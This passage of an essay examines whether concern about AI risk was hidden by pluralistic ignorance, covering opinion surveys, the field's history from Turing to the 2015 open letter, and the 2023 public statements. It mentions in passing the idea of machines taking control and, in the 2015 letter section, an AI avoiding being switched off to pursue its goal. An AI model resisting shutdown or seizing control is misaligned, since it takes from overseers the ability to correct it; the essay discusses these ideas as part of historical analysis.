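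In the German experiment, Barnfield and colleagues also checked whether the effects lasted. Shortly before the 2021 federal election, they showed about half of 2,801 participants a graphic with real poll results, such as 84% saying that the government was doing too little to protect the climate. Two weeks later, those who had seen it estimated public support for most of the policies to be 2 to 3 points higher than the others did. Among people whose initial estimates of support for a carbon tax were lowest, the difference was about 8 points. The graphic had no overall effect on people's own opinions or on whether they planned to fly less or change energy supplier. It initially made them think that parliament was more likely to pass some climate laws, but that effect had disappeared by the second survey, which took place after the election.

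Hearing that few others will act may influence people more than hearing that most will. According to Barnfield and colleagues, participants in an American experiment by Bolsen, Leeper and Shapiro (2014) became less willing to act on climate change when told, falsely, that few others would. Telling people that most others would act often made no difference. If the same is true of AI risk, a few prominent people who seem unconcerned could silence more people than an encouraging poll could persuade to speak.

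### Policies to protect future generations

A group of American psychologists asked about policies to protect future generations, a topic slightly closer to AI. They list advanced AI among the threats to those generations, but most of the policies concerned other subjects, such as pensions, access to voting and a retirement age for judges. They ran eight studies with a total of 6,464 participants.

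In one nationally representative sample, between 70% and 87% of Americans supported each of 20 policies. People in a second sample underestimated this support by 28 to 46 percentage points, and Democrats and Republicans were wrong by similar amounts. The error was therefore at least as large as the one about climate, even though these policies were less divisive, with most Republicans supporting 19 of the 20.

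The questions may have exaggerated the gap. The policy with 87% support was a committee to ensure that government spending on behalf of future generations is honest and successful, which few people would oppose. The survey offered no neutral answer and counted "somewhat support" as support. People guessing how many Americans support such a committee may have thought only of those who care about it, probably a much smaller group. The researchers acknowledge that idealistic wording and the lack of trade-offs could have affected support.

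In their last study, they showed about half of 796 participants bar charts of the real figures for the ten policies with the largest errors. These participants estimated public support at 76% on average, compared with 50% among those who hadn't seen the charts. Their own support was also higher, at 5.03 compared with 4.71 on a six-point scale.

The result may be compatible with the German one. A difference of 26 points in what Americans believed about others went with a difference of 0.32 in their own support. If the effect is proportional, a change of 3 points would shift support by only about 0.04, which the German experiment was too small to detect. Corrections might therefore work well when people are badly wrong but have little effect when they are nearly right. However, the Germans' impressions may have changed by more than 3 points at first, in which case the lack of any immediate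 change in their opinions is stronger evidence against an effect.

The American participants also gave their opinions minutes after seeing the charts, and some may have gone along with what they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Participants also didn't have to defend a policy in front of people who might ridicule them, so the experiment measured agreement rather than willingness to speak.

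Projection again affected the guesses. Participants with an exceptionally strong sense of duty to distant generations guessed, on average, that 52% of Americans supported the policies, while everyone else guessed 39%. The first group was more accurate, but perhaps only because they assumed that others were like them. On an issue where most people are indifferent, the same assumption would lead campaigners to expect support that doesn't exist.

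### What AI researchers thought their colleagues believed

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. The researchers said whether they agreed with a series of statements about AI, then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Together, the two sets of answers make it possible to measure how accurately the researchers judged their colleagues' views, but they date from May and June 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT.

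One statement was that understanding artificial general intelligence, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for the field. About 58% agreed, and the predictions were divided in much the same way. AI researchers in 2022 therefore don't seem to have shared a false belief that hardly anyone took the subject seriously. But they may not have known one another's opinions well, since people who picked a range at random would predict 50% on average, which is also close to 58%.

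The researchers were badly wrong about their colleagues' views on other subjects. They predicted that 47% would agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the latest large models didn't reflect what most of the field thought. About 67% of researchers considered most work in NLP to be of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than they predicted. Critics may have kept quiet, or their colleagues may have heard them but assumed they were a small minority.

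More confident researchers were not more accurate. Those who were completely confident in their predictions were off by an average of 21 points, a little more than those who were only slightly confident. Miller's point that people in pluralistic ignorance feel sure of their mistaken beliefs seems to apply to experts too.

In the same survey, about 36% of the researchers thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some others said they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison.

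Michael and colleagues noticed that publishing their results could create something close to common knowledge. Researchers already knew that artificial general intelligence was controversial, and now they could know that their colleagues knew it too. This might have made the subject safer to raise, but it wouldn't have given a worried researcher reason to think that most people agreed with her. Only about 5% of those eligible took part, and Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented.

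More recent surveys of experts ask only for their own opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those contacted. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. A researcher who guessed that half of the field was worried would seem to have guessed far too low compared with the first figure, but about right compared with the second. A study of second-order beliefs about AI risk would therefore have to use exactly the same question when asking people for their own opinions and for their guesses about others' opinions.

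Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Some AI researchers could therefore be silent because they don't know the arguments, rather than because they expect ridicule. These researchers have no hidden fear to voice, but telling them that their colleagues are worried might prompt them to read the arguments.

### High concern and misjudged concern

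Most Americans are now uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive opinions in every one. It also reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Of these questions, only Quinnipiac's is specifically about AI risk.

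High concern about AI does not by itself show that people misjudge one another. If 73% of Americans are concerned and most people guess roughly that, there is no pluralistic ignorance. If they guess 90%, they are overestimating concern, the opposite of their mistake about climate. The American results on climate give reason to suspect that people also underestimate concern about AI. But AI has divided the parties much less than climate has, and frequent reports of public alarm may have made people's guesses more accurate.

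A pollster could find out by also asking people what percentage of Americans they think would say they are concerned. No well-known survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked this about AI, either of the public or of legislators. Until one does, the claim that a worried majority wrongly thinks it is alone rests on analogy with other issues and on what people say about their own experience.

The available research on politicians' opinions of AI has the same gap. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

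ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so this is some of the better evidence for the rival explanation. The officials were answering a questionnaire rather than making speeches, which suggests that their private opinions changed when AI visibly improved. But public discussion of AI also grew enormously that year, and some officials may have been responding to other people's alarm, especially since about half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Hatz and colleagues didn't ask the officials what they thought their own colleagues believed, and none of the officials served in Congress or a state legislature.

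A politician who knows exactly how many voters are concerned may still have good reason to say nothing, because concern differs from salience, the weight voters give an issue when they choose a candidate. Someone can tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival and then vote based on food prices. A staffer who says that voters don't care about extinction could be underestimating their concern but still correctly predicting that it won't change how they vote.

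In the model of the hearing, a legislator gains less from speaking up when salience is low, even if her colleagues join her. If voters hardly reward her and her gain falls from 3 to 0.5, speaking is worthwhile only if the chance that enough colleagues will speak is at least 80%, up from 40%. Correcting her beliefs about her colleagues might then not be enough to persuade her to speak.

There is little direct evidence on how much AI risk affects how people vote, and the nearest substitute is tests of campaign messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Being moved by a message isn't the same as voting on it, but the result suggests that many people can fear extinction without being strongly motivated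 by it. It also gives politicians a reason to talk about AI without mentioning extinction, so more speeches about AI may not mean more attention to AI risk.

Salience can also depend on what politicians do. The political scientist Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center says that concern about AI is bipartisan and that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". He thinks either party could gain by convincing voters that it has the right approach. But if voters are waiting for politicians to offer them a choice while politicians wait for voters to make AI an election issue, both could keep waiting even if each knew exactly how worried the other was.

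## How AI risk became a respectable subject, 1951 to 2015

The idea that machines might take control from people is about as old as the electronic computer, and some of the most distinguished people in computing raised it. But most AI researchers treated it as science fiction until about 2014. Nobody seems to have surveyed what they thought their colleagues believed during those decades, so the evidence is mostly what they published, told journalists or remembered later.

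### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, who had worked out the mathematical foundations of computing, presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio discussion programme in 1951. He assumed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow from building them. He thought they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He also predicted great opposition to building them, partly from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. AI researchers, at least, later opposed such warnings more than they opposed building the machines.

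Turing didn't present the danger as urgent. *Mocking AI Panic*, a 2015 article, quotes him as saying that such machines were remote but "not astronomically remote", and that if they came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. Someone who believed him could reasonably have left the problem to later generations.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described an existing IBM checkers program that studied its past games and adjusted how it judged a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener argued that machines could do things their designers hadn't foreseen, and that they worked so fast that people might understand what a machine was doing only after it was too late to intervene. It was therefore vital to give the machine the right goal at the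 start. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. If a machine learned nuclear strategy from war games whose rules didn't match what the country wanted, it could win on points and destroy the country.

Wiener easily found an audience for his warnings. He published the article in *Science*, and when U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger unless people took a realistic attitude. But he complained that many people dismissed the danger because they assumed nothing could come out of a machine that hadn't been put into it.

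Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, made almost exactly that reply in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its core, that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and does only what people have instructed it to do. Samuel was arguing with Wiener rather than ridiculing him, but he missed Wiener's main point, because a machine needs no will of its own to carry out a badly chosen goal. Samuel (1981) was less polite in later comments on an older Wiener paper, writing that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified.

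I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. In a paper he drafted in 1963, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction."

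In his opening line, reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*, Good declares that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he also wanted people to prepare. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, Good proposed in 1970 that someone start an association to study the implications, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The timeline, which is incomplete, has only five entries for the years from then to 1993, one of them a novel and another by Good himself.

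In Granovetter's terms, Turing, Wiener and Good all had a threshold of 0, meaning they were willing to speak before anyone else had. Very few people had thresholds low enough to follow them. Their colleagues may also have heard the argument and sincerely thought it premature.

### Why researchers kept their distance

AI researchers had been embarrassed by their own forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Good's warning, one of the main early ones, also relied on a forecast that failed. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000.

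Disappointment also affected budgets. The British government cut most of its support for AI research after a damning review in 1973, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers still remembered these episodes decades later. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a compilation by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), includes a 2013 remark by Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". A warning about superintelligence can sound like hype, because saying that AI could overpower humanity implies that it could work extremely well.

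Some researchers worried about funding even after the subject had become more respectable. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that senior researchers contacted the people behind a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they feared its effect on the field's development and funding. This is direct evidence of pressure to keep quiet, but the motive was to protect funding, not to avoid ridicule. Learning that colleagues were privately worried about AI risk wouldn't have removed that motive.

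The subject's association with fiction invited ridicule. The Czech play *R.U.R.* had shown robots exterminating humanity in 1921, so anyone who seriously raised the possibility was repeating a familiar plot. Wiener made this worse by illustrating his argument with the sorcerer's apprentice and a genie from the *Arabian Nights*, and Samuel picked up on the genie in his reply. In 2021 Yampolskiy compiled a long list of insults from critics, including "Terminator-like fantasies" and "nerd Apocalypse". Given its date, the list is better evidence that the mockery continued than of how bad it was in 1980.

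### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, all prominent in the field. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future. After months of emails and calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the organisers chose partly because biologists had held their 1975 conference on DNA there.

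In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They attributed such ideas mainly to the public, futurists and science-fiction writers. The group that studied these concerns suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The chairs also thought the comparison with 1975 was limited, because the biologists had needed to act urgently, while AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

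But not all the panelists were dismissive. Some wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly, which would help establish how likely one was. David McAllester, who chaired the panel's discussion of long-term control, called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario", according to a newspaper report that Alexander quotes. Horvitz himself told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance of disaster was small.

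These reservations were less prominent than the reassurance. Six panelists presented the highlights at a major AI conference that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). A young researcher with private doubts could now see that the leaders of her field were comfortable, and that everyone else in the field could see it too. As in Morris and Shin's model, she would have had reason to give the leaders' comfort more weight when deciding what to say than when deciding what to believe.

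The panelists' calm was probably sincere. They had months to compare views, and if most of them had been hiding serious worry, some of it should have come out. They may have been guarded even among themselves, but no participant seems to have said so since. The panel also gave researchers a respectable setting to discuss the subject. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the long-running study he helped start at Stanford to the panel.

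### Expectations in 2013

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked in 2013 whether the world's elites would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts from people like Yudkowsky. In *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions.

He had already set out an argument for hope, whose structure he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman and which he didn't endorse. It has three steps:

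1. Visible signals will come before human-level AI. In areas such as vision, speech and games, performance had mostly improved smoothly.
2. Elites who see those signals will take safety measures, as governments had done about asteroids. Selfish people have a reason to help, because a disaster would kill them too.
3. Those measures will be enough, perhaps because early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

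Muehlhauser doubted every step. He saw a more than 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signals, pointed out that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and thought any safety measures they took would probably be inadequate.

The people he quoted disagreed mostly about incentives. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, noted that somebody would have profited if Germany had won the war with an atomic bomb, but nobody would profit if AI killed everyone, so people have a strong reason to solve the problem together. The economist James Miller gave reasons this might not be enough. The American and Chinese militaries could both prefer to develop AI slowly, yet each might rush for fear that the other would win. Companies might also take too much risk. If a project ended the world, no other investment would pay off either, so an investor can ignore that possibility. Robin Hanson,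 another economist, found Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely.

Paul Christiano expected it to become fairly clear that human-level AI was coming some time before it arrived, perhaps years, and he expected researchers and governments to grow more concerned as it did. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought elites might scramble to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late. Both assumed that concern would follow the evidence. Hardly anyone in the collection considered that elites might see the signals and stay silent because they expected one another to scoff. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came closest, having written that people were often dishonest with themselves and each other about the nuclear threat. The opinions came largely from people in or near Muehlhauser's circle, so they show what that group thought rather than what elites expected of themselves.

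### From Hawking's article to the open letter

AI risk became prominent within about a year. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began speaking about it at a conference in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, saying that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last.

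That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI could become far more intelligent than people and would then probably wipe them out. In a journal review, Brundage (2015) called the book clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. In October Elon Musk said that "with AI, we are summoning the demon", and in December Hawking told the BBC that AI would supersede humans.

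In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tegmark had helped found the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI's long-term risks. It was closed to the press. Alexander reports that Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, told the audience there was a significant chance of human-level AI within their lifetimes and that such AIs "will not be under our control".

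The open letter that FLI published later that month was much milder. It described AI's potential benefits as huge and recommended research on how to gain them while avoiding pitfalls. Its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it didn't mention extinction. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and both chairs of the Asilomar panel. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, the leaders of deep learning, also signed, although all three were playing down the danger at the time.

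A longer document that accompanied the letter was more specific, warning that an AI system pursuing a goal might rationally avoid being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. In the memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, the AI researcher David Krueger recalls telling colleagues at the time that even this document lacked urgency, probably because its drafters wanted wide support.

If Krueger was right, the drafters got wide support by making the letter reveal less about what its signers believed. Someone who thought human-level AI was centuries away could sign it as easily as someone who feared it within a decade. The signatures therefore made it common knowledge that prominent researchers approved of work on AI safety, but not that they feared for humanity. The one-sentence statement of 2023 was meant to establish that they did.

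### What researchers discovered about one another

Alexander quotes Russell as saying that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". This is the best evidence of pluralistic ignorance inside the field. But people who shared Russell's worry had more reason to confide in him than people who didn't. He also doesn't say how many senior people he meant or how long they had held this view, so some may have become worried only recently.

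Krueger arrived as a student in 2013 at the University of Montreal, then one of the world's main centres of deep learning. He thought his colleagues might have good reasons not to worry about AI, might be looking forward to it replacing humanity, or might not have thought much about it. A few did welcome being replaced, but the rest hadn't really thought about it. When somebody in a bar asked what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would probably eat the Earth, and everyone at the table looked at him as if he were crazy.

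Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, blamed the public alarm on people reading too much science fiction, and sent the research group an article criticising FLI's letter. Krueger's response started an email discussion that ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. According to the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Bengio soon softened his position to the view that a few people should probably think about the problem but that there were more pressing ones. He seems to have changed his mind a little after hearing arguments. Evidence and persuasion can explain that change, and none of this suggests that he had been hiding a fear.

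Meanwhile, journalists were telling the public that real AI researchers weren't worried. Alexander complained in May 2015 that articles kept quoting the same few sceptics. He had been interested in AI risk since about 2007, when people told him to come back once anyone besides internet crackpots believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates spoke out, people told him those men weren't experts. So he listed ten living AI researchers, along with Turing and Good, who had said superhuman AI might come soon or be extremely dangerous. FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna recommended the list two days later in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015).

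The list showed that such researchers existed, but not that they were common. Alexander chose them for their opinions, and they didn't all agree that the prospect was bad. Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed the idea of robots as humanity's heirs. A commenter also objected that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to become AI researchers.

Alexander also argued that the two camps were closer than the press coverage suggested. LeCun, perhaps the most vocal sceptic, had said that people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very far off. The believers mostly wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, and weren't asking for a ban. If Alexander was right, readers misunderstood the division within the field, though this wasn't a case of a worried majority whose members each thought they were alone.

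Andrew Ng was a firmer sceptic. He had sat on the Asilomar panel and was by now leading AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. According to Krueger, he said that worrying about AI risk was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that people would have plenty of time to notice the problem after the first settlers arrived. Bostrom and others disagreed, because they thought an AI able to improve itself might not leave that much time. Ng's opinion still seems to have been sincere and informed, so a poll showing that his colleagues were worried would have given him little reason to speak differently.

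### Progress, money and celebrity

Bart Selman, who had chaired the Asilomar panel with Horvitz, thought progress in AI was the main reason for the change. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides that FLI published, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that its members had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning programs that took perception for granted, while robots could perceive almost nothing. Now they could connect those programs to real perception. He also pointed to deep learning, whose success researchers had not predicted, and to commercial investment on an unprecedented scale.

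This strongly supports the rival explanation, because Selman was describing people he knew well, before and after the change. His explanation could still be incomplete, since the students in the smoke-filled room also said they had paid little attention to one another.

Progress in AI doesn't easily explain who changed their minds first. Hinton's online course impressed Krueger so much in 2012 that, within an afternoon, he shortened his estimate for human-level AI from about a century to a couple of decades. His colleagues in Montreal knew the same results better than he did, but few of them asked where the technology might lead. Krueger thinks they took up the question only because the publicity around Bostrom's book made them feel they had to defend their field.

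So celebrity played a part, but fame wasn't enough by itself. Turing and Wiener were also eminent, and they had the BBC, *Science* and a national news magazine as platforms. An obvious difference is that machines were much better in 2014 than in 1960. Celebrity also let critics dismiss the whole subject as the opinion of people who didn't work on AI. Russell's support should have answered that objection, but Krueger says deep learning researchers dismissed Russell as a representative of old-fashioned AI.

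Shortly after the conference, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organisations in the area, each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The donation helped turn AI risk from a topic of conversation into a field in which people could have careers. It came too late to explain the statements of 2014, although some researchers may have hoped for grants when they signed the letter.

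By 2016 researchers at conferences no longer mocked Krueger when he said he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They told him that was cool and described their own work on computer vision. The subject had become respectable, though most of them had not become worried. The letter, the grants and the example of senior colleagues seem to have made AI risk acceptable to work on, whatever people thought of the danger. If better AI had been the only cause of the change, researchers' private concern should have risen along with their tolerance.

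### What the episode supports

The history offers good evidence that people hold back when they expect dismissal. Alexander quotes Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, who introduced his views on superhuman AI by saying he risked "going out on a limb" in scientific circles. Krueger says he lay low when he first arrived in Montreal because he wasn't sure how people would react.

There is much less evidence that researchers were mistaken to expect ridicule, and it comes mainly from Russell's senior colleagues. Krueger's colleagues did think he was crazy, and the Asilomar panelists did consider the warnings overblown. The expectation of ridicule might still have been self-fulfilling in a weaker sense, if researchers never examined the question because nobody around them raised it.

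Open speech seems to have changed what people expected, as the friendlier reception in 2016 suggests, but better AI and Musk's money also helped. The events of 2014 and 2015 provide little evidence about whether policy follows what people say openly, because the signatories of the letter asked for research rather than legislation.

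## The public statements of 2023 and the retreat of 2024 and 2025

In the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI risk went from a subject most politicians had never mentioned to the topic of an international summit. By the middle of 2025, the British and American governments had both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Better evidence could explain why attention rose, but it can't easily explain why attention fell, because AI systems kept improving the whole time.

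### The pause letter and the White House

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released a much stronger model called GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the mild open letter of 2015, published a blunter one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers soon signed, and the count later passed 31,000. Elon Musk signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, who in 2015 had blamed alarm about AI on too much science fiction.

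The public learned from the letter that a leader of deep learning was now worried enough to ask for a halt. It learned less about the views of the people building the systems, because few of them signed. The letter combined fears about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control with a single remedy, a six-month pause. A laboratory researcher who feared extinction but thought the pause was useless would not have signed, and neither would one who found the whole idea silly.

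The letter also exposed a quarrel among people who wanted tighter control of AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)* that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harms to society. They thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to what the industry was already doing.

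The day after the letter became public, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI. He then quoted a MIRI researcher's warning that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die." The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records laughter in the room and from Jean-Pierre, who thanked the reporter for the drama and moved on. She also said the administration was taking AI very seriously, and she was laughing at least partly at the way he had asked. But ridicule can become common knowledge as easily as concern can, and anyone in Washington who was thinking of mentioning extinction now knew how a room full of reporters had reacted and that their colleagues had seen it too.

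President Biden was more careful the following week. When asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Zeke Miller, Associated Press, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*).

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May, saying that he wanted to speak more freely about AI's dangers. He had already told an interviewer in March that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. His resignation therefore revealed little about what he believed, but it showed how strongly he felt and that even one of the most famous scientists in the field thought his job limited what he could say. That is good evidence that people hold back, although the pressure he described came from working for a company with a stake in AI rather than from fear of looking foolish.

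Hinton's change of mind fits the rival explanation, that attention follows evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* quotes him as saying that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he obviously no longer did. He was judging the technology for himself, which most people who heard about his resignation couldn't do. For them, the resignation was evidence both about AI and that an eminent person could now say such things in public.

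### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. He said even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". This is a claim of pluralistic ignorance, and he was in a good position to know because he had just been asking experts to sign. But he was also promoting a campaign, and the people who confided in him may have been unusually worried, as with Russell in 2015.

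Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and one of the most prominent signatories, had made his concern public years before he signed. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *The Overton Window widens*, a blog post from the spring of 2023, quoted that line and cited recent coverage in the *New York Times* and *TIME* to reassure people who were nervous about raising AI risk. It argued that the range of acceptable opinion was already wider than they thought.

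The new information in May was that three competitors, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had signed the same sentence. Each could see that the others had signed, and so could their employees. An engineer who worried that talking about extinction would annoy the boss could now point to the boss's signature. The statement had gone first to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, and then to the laboratories, where some employees added their names. That order resembles one of Granovetter's chains, in which the people with the lowest thresholds act first.

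Its brevity made this easier. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that listing 30 proposals would have diluted the message. Suppose a letter makes five separate claims and each worried expert has an independent 80% chance of accepting each one. Only about 33% (0.8⁵) of them would accept all five, while 80% could sign a letter that made just one of the claims. A newspaper can also print a single sentence in full, so its readers know that other readers have seen the same words.

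The signatories' identities were also harder to dispute. Pranksters had added false names to the pause letter, including that of Yann LeCun, who didn't support it. The organisers of the one-sentence statement confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

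But the statement made no demands, so signing it required little of the signatories. On the day it appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if the executives really thought their current systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres immediately. The three critics guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. The statement made it common knowledge that the heads of three leading laboratories would call preventing extinction a priority, but it did not show what they would give up to prevent it.

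### A silent majority on the other side

A list of signatures doesn't show how many people declined to sign. Within weeks, some people who had welcomed the statement were warning each other that most AI researchers probably still didn't see extinction as a serious and imminent concern. They thought the senior signatories were making it easier for worried colleagues to speak up, but that campaigners who mistook the statement for a consensus would be unprepared for the pushback. If they were right, the statement could have corrected worried researchers' belief that they were alone while giving sceptical researchers the same mistaken belief about themselves.

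The typical researcher falls between the two camps, according to the best available figures. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023, and both times the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Someone who believes this expects things to turn out all right but could still consistently sign the statement.

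The two surveys also suggest that researchers' estimates of the danger changed much less than public discussion of it did, which supports the claim that people's willingness to speak openly depends on more than what they privately believe. However, the second survey's combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than the first survey's, and people have more reason to speak about a danger that seems closer. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also criticizes these surveys on the grounds that researchers who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

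The same campaigners worried that they had succeeded too early. They thought that if dangerous AI was still decades away, the public might look back on 2023 as a false alarm, and political leaders who had spoken up would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached. Others replied that by then AI would be doing too many impressive things for anyone to ridicule the earlier warnings.

### What officials and reporters said next

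The Center for AI Safety contrasted Jean-Pierre's laughter with a new White House research plan that called for work on the existential risk from artificial general intelligence. This was a real change in about two months, but the statement can't have caused it. Lazar and colleagues, writing on the day of the statement, already mentioned that a White House strategy document and the British prime minister's office had brought up extinction. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Jen Easterly, the head of the US cybersecurity agency, had warned a month before the statement that AI might be the most consequential and perhaps most dangerous technology of the century. ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton's interviews are more plausible causes of these early changes.

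After the statement, National Security Council spokesman John Kirby said the government took the issue "extremely seriously", according to Fox News. Jean-Pierre had used nearly the same words in March, so Kirby's answer is weak evidence of a new policy, though it had become easier to answer a question about extinction without laughing.

The statement's influence is easier to trace where officials cited it. In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously." The United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* records that he also welcomed the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. In September the president of the European Commission read the statement to the European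 Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Both could bring up extinction by quoting experts instead of admitting to a fear of their own, an advantage Grace had also seen in fire alarms.

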